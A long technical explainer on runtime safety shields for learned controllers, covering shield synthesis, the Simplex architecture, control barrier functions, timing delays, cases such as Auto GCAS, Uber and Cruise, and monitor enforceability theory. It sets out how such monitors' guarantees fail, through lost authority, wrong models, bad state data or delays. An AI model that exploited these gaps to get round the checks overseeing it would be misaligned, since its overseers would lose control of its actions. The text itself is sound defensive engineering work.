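Suppose the machine starts in the winning region *W*. Every state in *W* has at least one allowed command, because otherwise the last round would have removed it. The shield therefore always has a command to send. If the environment behaves as the model allows, every allowed command leads to a state in *W*, so the machine never leaves *W*. The program left out all states that break a rule at the start, so the machine never breaks one.

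A similar argument shows that the shield blocks nothing it could safely let through. If it blocks a command, at least one modelled outcome of that command is a state outside *W*. Suppose the program removed that state in round *n*. Every command from there has at least one outcome that was removed in an earlier round or already breaks a rule. The environment can therefore move the machine to states removed in earlier and earlier rounds and reach a violation within *n* steps, no matter what the controller and the shield do. A shield that let the original command through could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

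This holds only relative to the model. If the inflow is 1 litre a second on a given day, opening the valve at 94 litres brings the level to 97 at most, so the intervention was unnecessary, but the shield had no information about that day's inflow. Corsi and colleagues point out that dividing a robot's positions into grid cells, as their method does, preserves safety but can make the shield stricter than the real robot requires. Smaller cells reduce this extra strictness but take longer to compute. Heck and colleagues proved that shields which tolerate a small probability of violation cannot, in general, be both safe and fully permissive.

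Neither argument depends on the learned controller's internals, because the proof of safety covers any allowed command at each step. Corsi and colleagues' formal definition requires one shield to keep the machine safe with every learned controller, including those that choose commands based on the entire history. For example, the tank's shield would work even with a program written to make the tank overflow.

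Alshiekh and colleagues tested this with a deep neural network that played the video game *Seaquest*, steering a submarine using only the picture on the screen. They treated the network as a black box. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. With the shield in place, the network never broke either rule. The shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator rather than from the picture, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

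### Outside the model, every command wins

The system also wins the game if the environment does something that the model wrongly excludes. When this happens, the model enters an error state of its own. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a single "paradise state", from which the system can no longer lose.

The condition is necessary because, if departures from the model counted as losses, the environment could win from any state by emptying the tank in a second. The winning region would be empty and no shield could exist. A designer therefore has to exclude some events, and the game requires the system to perform only when those events don't happen.

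Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can only come after the environment has departed from the model, and their proof covers nothing that happens after that. Suppose a pipe bursts, and the level falls from 50 to 45 litres in a second while the valve is closed. The model allows a fall of at most 1 litre, so the game moves to the paradise state, where every command leads to a win. A shield built exactly according to the construction now allows every command. Even after a plumber has repaired the pipe, the shield would let the controller open the valve at 98 litres.

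The problem affects automatic synthesis in general, because the usual specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", which is true whenever an assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st appears, the system satisfies its specification even if it serves no planes at all. A system can also meet its specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The paper compares this to a football coach who promises to win as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one. Neither failure can happen to a shield whose model includes everything the real environment can do, since the environment then never leaves the model.

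### Five premises

The proof supports a claim about a real machine only if the machine matches what the proof describes. The guarantee can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. **Authority.** Every command reaches the machine through the shield, and the shield decides in time.
2. **Fallback.** The machine starts in a state where a safe command exists, and a safe command remains available at every later step.
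3. **Model.** Everything that happens in response to a command is among the outcomes that the environment model allows.
4. **State.** The shield knows which state the machine and its surroundings are in.
5. **Specification.** The formal rules exclude everything that the designers want to exclude.

*Therefore, the machine never does what the designers want to exclude, whatever happens inside the learned controller.*

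If the first four premises hold, the machine stays in the winning region and so satisfies the formal rules. The specification premise connects those rules to what people want. If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, although the machine may still stay safe by luck.

The assumption of authority fails if a technician can turn the valve by hand or another program can operate it, because the proof covers only commands that pass through the shield. It also fails if the shield is too slow for the tank's table, which assumes a decision every second. If the shield takes two seconds to order the valve closed at 98 litres, up to 4 more litres can flow in meanwhile.

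The fallback premise requires the machine to start in the winning region, which the construction can't ensure. If someone switches on the shield at 97 litres, just after the valve has opened, the tank is already outside that region. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined response for such cases, such as braking or landing for a vehicle or drone, but the proof doesn't cover what happens next. They add that no shield exists where no safe command exists, and that the practical remedy is then to lower the safety requirement, if possible. Once the machine is in the winning region, the proof shows that a safe command always remains, provided that the hardware can carry it out, which a jammed valve would prevent. In designs that aren't computed from a game, an engineer has to establish separately that the fallback keeps working.

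A small error in the model can break the guarantee. If the water pressure rises and the open valve lets in 2.5 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 93 + 7.5 = 100.5 litres. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that it can't protect against a danger the model leaves out.

A faulty gauge causes the same problem even when the model is perfect. If the gauge reads 3 litres low, the shield permits opening at a reading of 93 litres when the tank holds 96, and the level can reach 102. The standard construction assumes that the shield knows the exact state, which Könighofer and colleagues concede may be unrealistic.

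Suppose the building's fire service needs a reserve of 20 litres, but the specification omits this requirement. The shield then lets the level fall to 1 litre while still satisfying every formula. A better model or gauge would not reveal the omission, because the shield is following its rules.

None of the five premises is about the controller's internals, but the controller's behaviour can affect whether they stay true. A controller that switches the valve every three seconds, as often as the rules permit, switches it 28,800 times a day. The shield allows all of these commands while the water level is mid-range. If the valve wears out and no longer closes fully, water flows in even when the valve is set to closed, which the model excludes. A controller that switched once an hour would keep the model true for much longer.

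### Rules that change while the machine runs

The tank's rules stay the same, but a robot in an unfamiliar building learns where obstacles are only when its sensors detect them, so the places its rules forbid change as it moves. Corsi and colleagues extended shields to this situation. They divided the area around the robot into a grid of cells, each of which might contain an obstacle. A grid of 400 cells has 2^400 possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step would delay the robot's commands.

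Before the robot starts, their method computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. At run time, it takes the shields for the cells that turn out to be occupied and keeps only the commands that all of them allow. This discards no safe commands, because a command that is safe with several obstacles is also safe with each of them alone. But in a narrow passage, the shield for the obstacle on the left may allow only a right turn while the shield for the one on the right allows only a left turn, which leaves no command. The method therefore removes such states, then the states from which the robot could be forced into them, and so on. This repeats the computation of the winning region, on a game that is smaller because many commands have already been removed.

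A new rule can also arrive when the robot is somewhere the new shield has no safe command. To prevent a gap in protection, each shield treats everything beyond the sensors' range as an obstacle and keeps the robot inside the area it has already seen. If the new shield can't take over yet, the old one stays in use, and it remains valid because the obstacles in its area haven't moved. Corsi and colleagues' proof therefore requires all obstacles to be stationary, and it wouldn't hold if a person walked down the corridor. The rule also now comes from the sensors, so the specification omits any obstacle that they miss.

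In simulation, the robot never collided, though it sometimes got stuck. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the size of the grid cells. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. But the robot in the model receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. A simulation can be paused until the update finishes. On a real robot with the same command rate, a one-second update would arrive ten commands late and violate the authority premise.

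Other recent shields adapt to different changes. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025), the shield starts out cautious and allows more as the machine learns about its surroundings. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) handles new rules and actuator failures, and also pursues liveness properties such as "the robot keeps returning to its charging station". Blocking unsafe commands can't achieve this, so the shield shifts the controller's probabilities towards commands that make progress. An operator can adjust the strength of this shift while the robot is running.

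## Fallback controllers, barrier functions and the need to act in time

The tank's shield needed no separate fallback, because the program that computed it had already found a safe command for every state in the winning region. Few machines are simple enough for that kind of search. A car's speed and position vary continuously, and a grid fine enough to describe them and everything else that matters on a road can have too many cells to search. Engineers therefore often write the fallback themselves, such as "brake as hard as possible". They then have to show that it works from wherever the learned controller has taken the machine, and that it takes over in time.

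### Simplex

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and the computer scientist Lui Sha published a paper on it in 2001. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program, BubbleSort, always sorts a list correctly, but can't prove the same of a much faster one. They run the fast program in a compartment where it can rearrange the items but can't add, remove or alter any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program hasn't finished when a timer runs out, BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever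 the fast program does.

A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to let it through anyway, provided that the simple controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. Simplex has three components:

- The *advanced controller* performs the task well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network.
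- The *baseline controller* is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe from a certain set of states, called the recoverable region.
- The *decision module* lets the advanced controller's command through if the machine would still be in the recoverable region one step later. Otherwise it switches to the baseline controller.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed *v*, with deceleration *b*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. Its recoverable region consists of the states in which every obstacle is further away than that. At 10 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is 100/10 = 10 metres.

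If a command can have several outcomes, all of them must lie in the recoverable region. The proof of safety then works like the one for the tank, with the recoverable region in place of the winning region.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary one can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller comes mostly from its long record, which is weaker than a proof but covers real weather and hardware.

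Sha says engineers must verify that faults in such a system's complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have considered. The first two requirements belong to the premise of authority. If both controllers share a processor, for example, an endless loop in the complex one can keep the simple one from running.

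### Proving that the fallback works

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on Simplex, including recent ones, assume a verified baseline controller and a correct switch. Without that verification, the safety guarantee is lost.

The proof is hard because it has to cover unlimited time. A common method, reachability analysis, computes a set at each time step that contains every state the machine could reach, and makes the set slightly larger than necessary so that it leaves none out. If a new set lies inside the earlier ones, the machine can't reach any new states and the proof is complete. But the excess accumulates, so the sets may keep growing and the proof may never finish. Even when it does finish, the region proved safe can be much smaller than the region that is actually safe, and the decision module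 then switches to the fallback controller when it doesn't need to.

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small region of states proved safe and enlarge it while the machine runs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would lead outside the region, the baseline controller takes over, and a program checks whether the baseline could have handled the state the command would have led to. If so, that state joins the region and the same command is allowed next time. If not, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region.

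Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without an advance proof of the baseline controller. At each step, their system does the following:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends safely, such as "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill".
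3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the machine. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever, the module stores the sequence and sends its first command.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the module sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and an obstacle is 11.5 metres ahead. Holding speed for 0.1 seconds takes 1 metre and braking takes 10, so the car would stop half a metre short of the obstacle, and the module accepts the sequence. One step later the obstacle is 10.5 metres away. Holding speed again would leave only 9.5 metres for braking, so the module rejects the new sequence. The car follows the stored sequence instead, brakes, and stops half a metre short.

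The stored sequence is always safe because the module replaces it only with another that has passed the check, so neither controller has to be proven safe. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks, two aircraft collided without the decision module. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle simultaneously and stayed 1,500 feet apart, in a manoeuvre that resembled a roundabout.

Black-Box Simplex still depends on a correct decision module, an accurate model and a safe sequence to start from. Someone also has to know what "safe forever" means for the particular machine. A stationary car is usually safe, but not on a railway crossing. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of them fly in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial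 on shields and similar safety filters, adds the example of a spacecraft entering an orbit that never comes too close to its target.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in control after a switch, so the machine remains safe but may never finish its task. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex tries to correct the neural network before returning control to it.

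While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps outputting commands, but they are not executed. A simulation predicts the state each command would have produced one step later, and training penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The decision module hands control back when a longer simulation shows that the network wouldn't trigger another switch soon, or when the machine is far enough from the region's edge. Such a margin prevents rapid switching back and forth, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant.

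Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem. After a million training steps, they ran each network from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained with the penalty never proposed an unrecoverable command, while those trained on the baseline's replacement commands proposed at least one in every run.

If retraining made the network worse, the decision module would switch more often, but the machine would be just as safe.

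### Barrier functions

A decision module that waits until the last moment and then brakes fully is safe but abrupt. A control barrier function allows smaller, earlier corrections. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, so *h* acts as a safety margin.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, a system never leaves such a set exactly when *h* isn't decreasing at any point where *h* = 0. As a rule for a controller, this is impractical, because it requires nothing until the machine is already at the edge. Ames and colleagues instead limit how fast the margin may shrink everywhere in the set:

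d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with a constant γ. The margin can then shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. It stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never reaches zero.

Among all commands *u* that satisfy this condition, a filter sends the one closest to the learned controller's command *k*, which it finds by minimising ½‖*u* − *k*‖². If *k* already satisfies the condition, the filter sends it unchanged. For many machines the condition is a linear inequality in *u*, so finding the closest command is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

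For the car, let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle and *a* the commanded acceleration. A suitable margin is the distance that would remain after full braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Apart from scaling, Hobbs and colleagues use the same function for a car driving towards a wall. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), so the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

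| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter begins to brake gently when the obstacle is 20 metres away. A larger γ makes the braking start later and more abruptly. With γ = 10 per second, the car may hold its speed until the obstacle is 11 metres away.

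Finding *h* is the hard part. If a designer uses only the distance, *h* = *d*, its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't include the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to correct. Including the braking distance in *h* fixes this, but only if the car can brake at *b*. The basic version in Ames and colleagues' paper assumes that commands have no upper limit. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge is finding a large set of states that the machine can stay inside with the motors and brakes it actually has.

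If something pushes the machine out of the safe set, a barrier function's filter steers it back, because the margin *h* is then negative and the condition requires it to grow. The tank's shield, by contrast, allowed every command once a burst pipe had taken the water level outside its model. But the barrier function's filter may require more than the machine can do. At 10 m/s and 9 metres from the obstacle, it would require braking at 5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for cases where no available command satisfies the condition.

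The Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, lets anyone submit code over the internet to drive its small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking all this code in advance would take too long, so a filter based on barrier functions makes the smallest corrections that prevent collisions. The same kind of filter can correct the commands of a vision-language-action model.

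### Switching, correcting and looking up

Simplex, barrier filters and the discrete shields computed from a game all pass safe commands through unchanged. They differ in what engineers prepare in advance and in what replaces unsafe commands.

| | Simplex | Barrier filter | Discrete shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | A baseline controller and its recoverable region | A function *h* and a limit on how fast it may shrink | A table of allowed commands for every state |
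| Replacement for an unsafe command | Whatever the baseline controller does | The closest command that satisfies the limit | Another command from the table |
| States it treats as safe | Those from which this baseline controller succeeds | Those where *h* is zero or positive | Those from which some choice of commands succeeds |
| Main difficulty | Proving the baseline controller | Finding *h* | The number of states |

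The set of safe states can differ a great deal between these methods. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and an obstacle appears 8 metres ahead. A baseline controller that only brakes can't prevent the collision, so the state lies outside its recoverable region. If the car could still swerve into an empty lane, the state would belong to the winning region of a shield whose model includes steering. It would be in a barrier filter's safe set only if the designer had built swerving into *h*.

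Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and barrier filters in a simulation of a vehicle whose controller kept accelerating towards a wall. The switching methods jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, whereas the barrier filters changed the command gradually and were slightly more cautious. The choice between them mostly affects comfort, wear and how much the filter restricts the controller.

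### What a delay costs

The car's 10-metre braking distance starts where the brakes take hold. Before that, a sensor has to measure the distance, the shield has to finish its check, and the command has to reach the brakes. If this takes τ seconds, the car travels another *v*τ metres. The last distance at which the shield can safely order full braking is therefore

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*)

This is 1 + 10 = 11 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and 5 + 10 = 15 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds.

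A slow shield can still give a guarantee if its designer accounts for the delay. For a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s², a shield that takes half a second to act and starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle is as safe as one that takes a tenth of a second and starts at 11. The slower shield reduces performance because the car has to stay four metres further from everything it might hit. The guarantee fails when the delay is longer than the designer assumed. If the shield starts braking at 11 metres but the brakes take hold half a second later, only 6 metres remain. The square of the impact speed is then 100 − 2 × 5 × 6 = 40, so the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

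The formula also applies only if the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² in that half second, the car covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the last safe distance rises to 17.35 metres. A shield that can't inspect the controller has to allow for this acceleration even if the controller has never accelerated towards an obstacle.

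Vision-language-action models often issue their commands in batches. Suppose a batch lasts one second and the shield checks the surroundings only when a new batch arrives. If someone steps into the road just after a check, the shield responds up to a second later. Adding the usual 0.1 seconds, the delay can reach 1.1 seconds, and the last safe distance is then 21 metres. Checking the whole batch in advance doesn't help unless the model used for the check covers everything people might do during that second.

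A better design lets the shield check every command just before it reaches the motors and discard the rest of the batch if necessary. The delay is then 0.1 seconds again, however long the batches are. The learned controller can also take any amount of time to compute the next batch, provided that the shield has a safe command to send in the meantime. The stored sequence in Black-Box Simplex provides such commands.

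Another way to save time is to do most of the reasoning before the machine starts. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with reachability analysis on board. A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, can reduce long-term safety to a few arithmetic conditions that can be evaluated very quickly in each control cycle. Reachability analysis must be repeated every cycle and looks only a short time ahead, but it can handle more detailed vehicle models and needs less human work.

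Lin and colleagues used both arithmetic conditions and reachability analysis on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. The arithmetic conditions checked whether the car could still reach its next waypoint as planned, and the reachability analysis checked for an imminent collision. The fallback controller took over only when a collision threatened, and it steered towards a safe state that the system had found by trying commands close to earlier safe ones. Trying more commands makes it more likely, but not certain, that one works, so the fallback premise holds only with some probability in this design.

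Hobbs and colleagues note that testing a predicted path at separate moments doesn't strictly prove that it stays safe in between. At 10 m/s, with a test every 0.1 seconds, the tested points are a metre apart, so the tests could miss a lamp post between them. Smaller time steps or an extra margin around obstacles can prevent this.

The basic theory of barrier functions assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. With γ = 10 per second, the filter lets the car hold its speed when it is 11 metres from the obstacle. If the next correction comes half a second later, the car is only 6 metres away and needs 10 metres to stop. The survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites work that adapts the method to controllers that update at intervals and to commands that arrive late.

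### Saving pilots from the ground

The US Air Force has used an automatic fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital terrain map. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a Simplex design with a human pilot as the advanced controller.

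In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both figures include only successes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these, which is an impressive rate for a fallback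 but not a guarantee.

Some of the gap is deliberate, because the Auto GCAS designers ranked "prevent collisions" third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The premise of authority is false in each of these cases, and the designers accepted this because an unwanted recovery can also be fatal.

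They had another reason to avoid unnecessary recoveries. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A shield that people can switch off therefore stays in use only if it rarely interferes. In a 1995 study of how late the system could wait, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

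Two fallbacks can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid the ground may steer an aircraft into another one, and a separate system that prevents mid-air collisions may command a dive. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on both kinds of protection. A combined system selects only manoeuvres that avoid both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues report that integrating the systems greatly increases cost and development time. The alternative is to keep the systems separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. An aircraft might then avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone, even though each fallback works correctly on its own.

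### A fighter and two cars

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments, under run-time assurance. In 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controllers off, but the research agency DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during 21 test flights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify a separate safety layer again each time they change the controller, which makes such a layer suitable for this pace. The flights support the premise of authority, since people and protective software could override the learned controllers at any time. They are weaker evidence about the fallback, because the safety pilots didn't need it in the dogfights.

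The premise of authority was false in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for which command should take priority if both systems sent one. Brooks's robots had also needed a rule for which layer took priority.

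Delay also mattered. Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to delay emergency braking for one second to guard against false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. Factory emergency braking has no proof behind it either, so it might not have saved Herzberg, but it couldn't have done so without authority over the brakes.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre harmed a pedestrian. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as it was designed to do for safety after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because she was still underneath. Cruise later said that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and changed the software so that the car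 would stay where it was in such a case.

Pulling over is a safe command only when nobody is under or beside the car. The fallback premise requires a command that is safe in the present state, and a manoeuvre designated as a fallback may not be. The car also had the wrong information about its state, so the state premise was false too.

### Errors in the shield's own code

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that a second shield to check the first would need a third. The proof about the tank covers a table of allowed commands, but not the program that reads the gauge, looks up the table and signals the valve. If a programmer confuses litres with gallons, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

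A reversed inequality is enough to cause this kind of failure, and one appears in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial. In an example with a backup controller, the text explains that the backup should take over near the edge of the safe set, where *h* is small. The printed condition instead activates it when *h* is greater than or equal to a small positive number, which is true deep inside the set. A programmer who copied the formula would build a shield that interferes while the machine is safe and stops interfering as it nears the edge. Readers can spot the mistake because the text describes the intended behaviour.

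The Boeing 777 uses redundant computers to survive hardware faults, but if they all run the same program and a formula in it is wrong, every copy gives the same wrong answer. Sha therefore combines hardware redundancy with a second, simpler controller whose software comes from a different source.

Engineers can reduce the risk by having a program generate the shield's code from the proof, so that nobody has to translate the mathematics by hand. Lin and colleagues used a tool called ModelPlex, which turns a verified model of a controller into the conditions that the shield checks at run time. But the theorem prover works with exact real numbers, whereas an ordinary computer rounds them, and the compiler that produces the machine code may contain errors. In 2018 André Platzer and other researchers presented VeriPhy, which extends the chain of proofs from the verified model to the machine code.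 It calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of rounded numbers, and uses a compiler that has been proved correct.

Separate hardware can strengthen the guarantee. Sha and his collaborators proposed building the simple controller into a configurable chip, using code generated from a verified design, so that an operating system crash couldn't affect it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on a separate computer instead.

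Large systems usually need several such proofs, because the sensors' monitor, the backup controller and the switch are separate components. Engineers can verify each one under stated assumptions about its inputs, then check that the other components guarantee those assumptions. For example, a proof about the switch may assume a new distance reading every 0.1 seconds, and engineers then have to prove that the sensor software delivers one. If an aircraft's navigation unit fails and nothing checks its data, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate hardware and software tests monitor the data that Auto GCAS receives.

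Hobbs and colleagues warn that a shield adds components that can fail and gives attackers another target. They advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller completely.

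## What can be enforced without seeing inside the controller

A shield cannot enforce some kinds of rule even if all five premises hold, meaning that it controls every command, always has a safe one available, and works from a correct model, the true state and the right rules. It observes only one course of events, step by step, and has no information about what the learned controller would have done if things had gone differently.

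Computer security researchers studied this limit years before shield synthesis existed. They worked on monitors, which run alongside an untrusted program, such as code a web browser downloaded, and step in when the program is about to break a rule.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that observe only the steps a program takes and have a single response, which is to stop the program. Firewalls work like this, and so do the access checks in an operating system. Any rule that such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

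1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, because the monitor observes no other.
2. A run that has broken the rule can't become acceptable again later. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some point.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has received a payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who has done nothing so far might still deliver later.

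A monitor that can only stop the program also can't enforce some safety properties. One example is the rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. The deadline makes this a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops, so stopping it can't prevent a violation. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

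Most rules about physical machines resemble the version with a time limit in seconds. A car can keep moving after its software stops, and the lorry behind it can keep moving even if the car stops. A shield therefore has to send its own command early enough to work. Schneider saw no material difference between replacing a step and halting, and assumed only that the monitor can stop the program, whereas a shield needs the fallback premise.

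Halting also makes monitors easy to combine. Two monitors running together enforce both of their rules, since either can stop the program. Shields are harder to combine, because together they may allow no command at all, as happened to the robot in the narrow passage.

### Holding steps back and adding new ones

Later theory introduced the *edit automaton*, a monitor that can suppress a program's steps or insert its own while the program keeps running. These extra powers let it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

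Suppose every customer who takes goods from an online shop must eventually pay. A customer who has taken goods without paying may still pay later, so a monitor that can only halt the system has no good time to halt it. An edit automaton can hold the order back until the payment arrives and then release both together, so honest customers get their goods after a short delay. If no payment arrives, the warehouse never receives the order.

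This works because an order has no effect while the monitor holds it back. A steering command can't wait, since the car keeps moving. For a robot, the ability to insert steps is more useful. If a robot has to keep returning to its charging station, a shield can drive it there whenever an hour has passed without a visit. The shield then enforces a stricter rule with a deadline, which is a safety property. To meet the deadline, it must keep the robot close enough to the station.

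### Rules about more than one run

Some rules can't be checked on a single run, however long it lasts. Suppose a cleaning robot starts at nine when the family is out and at ten when someone is home. A burglar watching through the window can tell from the start time whether the house is empty. No single run shows this fault. A run in which the family is out and cleaning starts at nine could also come from a robot that starts at nine every day, which reveals nothing. A monitor that observes this run can't tell the two robots apart, so it must stop both or neither.

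The leak is a difference between runs, because the robot would have started at a different time if the family had been at home. Whether a rule about information flow holds depends on the set of all runs a program can produce, so Schneider excluded such rules from what monitors can enforce exactly. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later called conditions on sets of runs *hyperproperties*.

A shield can leak information that the controller alone would keep secret. Suppose the robot's controller randomly chooses to clean at nine or ten, whether or not anyone is at home, so its timetable doesn't reveal whether the house is empty. The family then adds a shield that forbids cleaning before ten while someone is in the house. Now anyone who sees the robot cleaning at nine can tell that the house is empty. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a secrecy rule that the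 controller satisfied on its own.

The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "cleaning always starts at ten". Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow do this. The stricter rule also blocks the random timetable, which was harmless before the shield interfered with it.

### What access to the program adds

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitoring with two methods that use the program's code. Static analysis examines a program before it runs and either accepts or rejects it. Program rewriting changes a program before it runs so that it obeys the rule, while preserving the behavior of any program that already obeyed it.

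Static analysis can decide whether a program always ends within 100 steps, by simulating it on every input it could read in that time, but it can't decide in general whether a program ever writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor can still enforce a rule against such writes, because it only has to detect when the program is about to make one. Shields have the same advantage over neural network verification.

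Rewriting a program can enforce rules that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a directory containing a secret file that untrusted programs must not detect. The rule requires each program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to determine what the program would have done without the file, which is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. A rewriter avoids this problem by changing the program so that every listing of the directory omits the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect the behavior of those that would have ignored it.

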